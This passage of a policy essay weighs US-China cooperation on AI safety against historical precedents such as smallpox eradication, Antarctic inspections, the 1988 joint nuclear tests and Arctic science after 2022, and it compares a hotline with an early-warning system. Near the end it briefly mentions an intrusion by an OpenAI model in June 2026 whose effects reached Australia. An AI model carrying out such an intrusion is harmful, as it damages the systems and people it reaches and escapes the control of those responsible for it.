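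Credit is probably easier to share for safety work than for the models themselves. In 1988 each superpower hosted one nuclear explosion and measured the other's, so neither seemed to be taking instruction from the other. Similarly, two AI laboratories could each set a test for the other's model, and both governments could announce the results together.

### Hosts and costs

A host organisation clearly helped with smallpox, but Antarctic inspections worked without one for over forty years, and the two superpowers arranged the 1988 tests between themselves. The most powerful host anyone proposed, the Baruch Plan's Atomic Development Authority, was never created. A host seems to matter most when many countries take part, or when one rival would otherwise have to take instructions from the other. The United States and China can exchange warnings without a host, but if they wanted shared inspectors,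 they would need a body that both belonged to.

Cooperation cost little in almost every case, so low cost explains little about the outcomes. Smallpox eradication was inexpensive for what it achieved, yet the campaign still ran short of money. A warning channel would also cost very little compared with the harm one misunderstanding could cause. Slowing AI development would cost much more, mainly in losses to companies.

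### Private profits

None of the historical cases involved private profits on the scale of AI's. The trade in reactors came closest, and France resisted stricter rules for its customers for years. Even there, governments controlled most of the technology. In AI, companies own the leading models, employ the people who understand them and expect to earn a great deal from the next ones.

Companies seeking profit can influence what governments want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves their interests. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* after Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". This is good evidence that companies encouraged the rivalry, but not that they created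 it, since both governments have their own military reasons for competing.

Commercial interest is sometimes compatible with cooperation. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The controls help his company, Anthropic, by holding back its Chinese competitors, but his position also shows that the head of a leading company can support safety talks with a rival country. Companies have reason to fear a serious accident anywhere, since governments might respond by shutting down everyone's systems.

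A limit could also leave most of a company's income intact. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power between research on new capabilities and everything else. In their example, such research takes 66 per cent of computing power without a slowdown. With one, it takes 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. They accept that companies could cheat a simple audit of these figures, but estimate that a stricter one could keep the error to about 6 per cent. A company under this limit would lose future products more than present sales, but investors who have paid for those products would still object.

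Governments can also overrule companies when they think security is at stake. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American cloud companies lose Chinese customers under such rules. Profits therefore make an agreement with China harder to reach, but not impossible. Any agreement would need national laws behind it, because a promise by the US government doesn't bind American companies.

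### What happened to Arctic science after 2022

Arctic research met most of the six conditions before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It was cheap, much of it had little military value, and the Arctic Council, the forum of the eight Arctic states, hosted it. Much of it collapsed anyway when the seven other members suspended projects tied to the Russian state. By May 2024, all of one international environmental monitoring network's bases in Russia, nearly a third of its total, were offline. The council's working groups have since resumed some work, but they meet only virtually.

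The losses are serious for both sides. Without Russian data, climate models are less reliable and forecasts of storms and sea ice are less accurate, which makes shipping more dangerous. Everyone's interest in the data was as strong as before, but that was not enough to keep the exchange going.

Some arrangements survived. Norway and Russia still jointly manage fishing in the Barents Sea under a system they began in the 1970s, and the five-country polar bear agreement of 1973 remains in force. Both are narrow, and each country carries them out itself. The polar bear agreement never required intrusive inspections or large payments. Norway and Russia also depend on the same fish stocks, which either country could ruin for both.

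Two of the Belfer Center's four criteria for judging Arctic cooperation are not among the six conditions. They are whether scientists agree on the problem and whether governments let them work on it without interference. The second criterion explains the collapse of Arctic cooperation better than any of the six conditions. Scientists in Russia and the West still broadly agreed about Arctic warming, but they lost much of their freedom to work together. Some Western researchers lost contracts after visiting Russia. Russian authorities arrested the public health researcher Aleksei Dudarev for treason after he contributed to an Arctic Council programme, and in 2025 a new law let the security services monitor scientists' contacts with foreigners. In the smallpox campaign, by contrast, political leaders took so little interest that health officials could settle most matters themselves.

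AI does poorly on both of these criteria. Experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and neither government is likely to let its AI engineers meet the other's unsupervised. A crisis over Taiwan could end technical exchanges as quickly as the invasion of Ukraine did. The parts most likely to survive are those each country can carry on alone, such as testing its own models against a common standard. The warning channel is harder to protect, and both sides would especially need it during a crisis, when they would be least willing to talk.

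### Cases chosen because they succeeded

People remember smallpox and Antarctica because cooperation worked there, but much of the cooperation between rival powers failed. The Belfer Center describes Cold War cooperation on Arctic science as often unsuccessful, and few people have heard of those failures.

Looking only at successes can make an irrelevant condition seem important. Suppose rivals attempted 16 cheap projects and 4 expensive ones, and a quarter of each group succeeded. Four of the five successes would be cheap projects, so low cost would seem to help even though it made no difference. Including failures such as the Baruch Plan and India's bomb only partly corrects this bias, because those cases are also famous. Vaynman and Volpe's study of 24 weapon technologies is less prone to it, since it includes technologies on which states reached no agreement. The study supports the importance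 of separability in arms control.

There are also too few cases. Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Governments also cooperated for different reasons. Johnson wanted something uncontroversial to show the world during the Vietnam War, while Eisenhower calculated that giving away uranium would improve America's relative position. If motives varied this much, the conditions the cases share may be partly a coincidence.

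Timing may instead explain much of the pattern. Atoms for Peace, the Soviet decision to join the Geophysical Year, the smallpox proposal and the Antarctic Treaty all came within seven years of Stalin's death in 1953, and the joint nuclear tests came under Gorbachev. Perhaps a thaw made cooperation possible, and these projects were simply the ones available. The thaw can't explain everything, because the smallpox campaign continued through the Vietnam War. The United Nations also approved World Weather Watch, a global weather observing system that grew out of the Geophysical Year, six months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It seems easier to keep a project going through bad relations than to start one. If so, the summits of 2026 matter to AI safety mostly as a chance to start a project before relations get worse again.

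### A pathogen or a missile?

Most comparisons between AI and the Cold War start from nuclear weapons. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that this leads governments to build the wrong thing, and would prefer an early-warning system to a hotline. The usual model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the new AI channel between the US and China resembles it. By several accounts, the AI channel is only an open line between the American treasury secretary and the Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff. Yang points out that most AI risk is unlike nuclear weapons, all of which belong to a few states that keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from a small minority in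 February 2026 to a majority in September.

The comparison with disease is right about how AI spreads. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and a fault in it can appear in many countries at once, where neither Washington nor Beijing would be the first to notice. The smallpox campaign suggests that an early-warning system would need an agreed definition of a case, people in many countries who look for cases, and laboratories that both sides trust to examine them. When nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model, software makers can still repair the systems it might attack, much as smallpox teams vaccinated the people around each patient.

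But smallpox was unusually easy to recognise, while an AI failure may look like an ordinary software fault or an attack by criminals. Companies and governments also want to keep AI, whereas almost everyone wanted to be rid of smallpox. A company that reports an AI incident may lose customers. AI can also follow orders, unlike a virus. If a government deliberately uses it to attack a power grid, the nuclear comparison fits much better, because the victim needs to know quickly who did it and what they intend.

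The two approaches therefore suit different dangers. A hotline works better if technicians have already found out what happened. An early-warning system requires more work from governments, since it needs reports from many countries and a staff to assess them, but it would also cover incidents that a bilateral hotline misses. After the OpenAI model's intrusion in June 2026, for example, the people who most needed a warning were in Australia, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have reached them.
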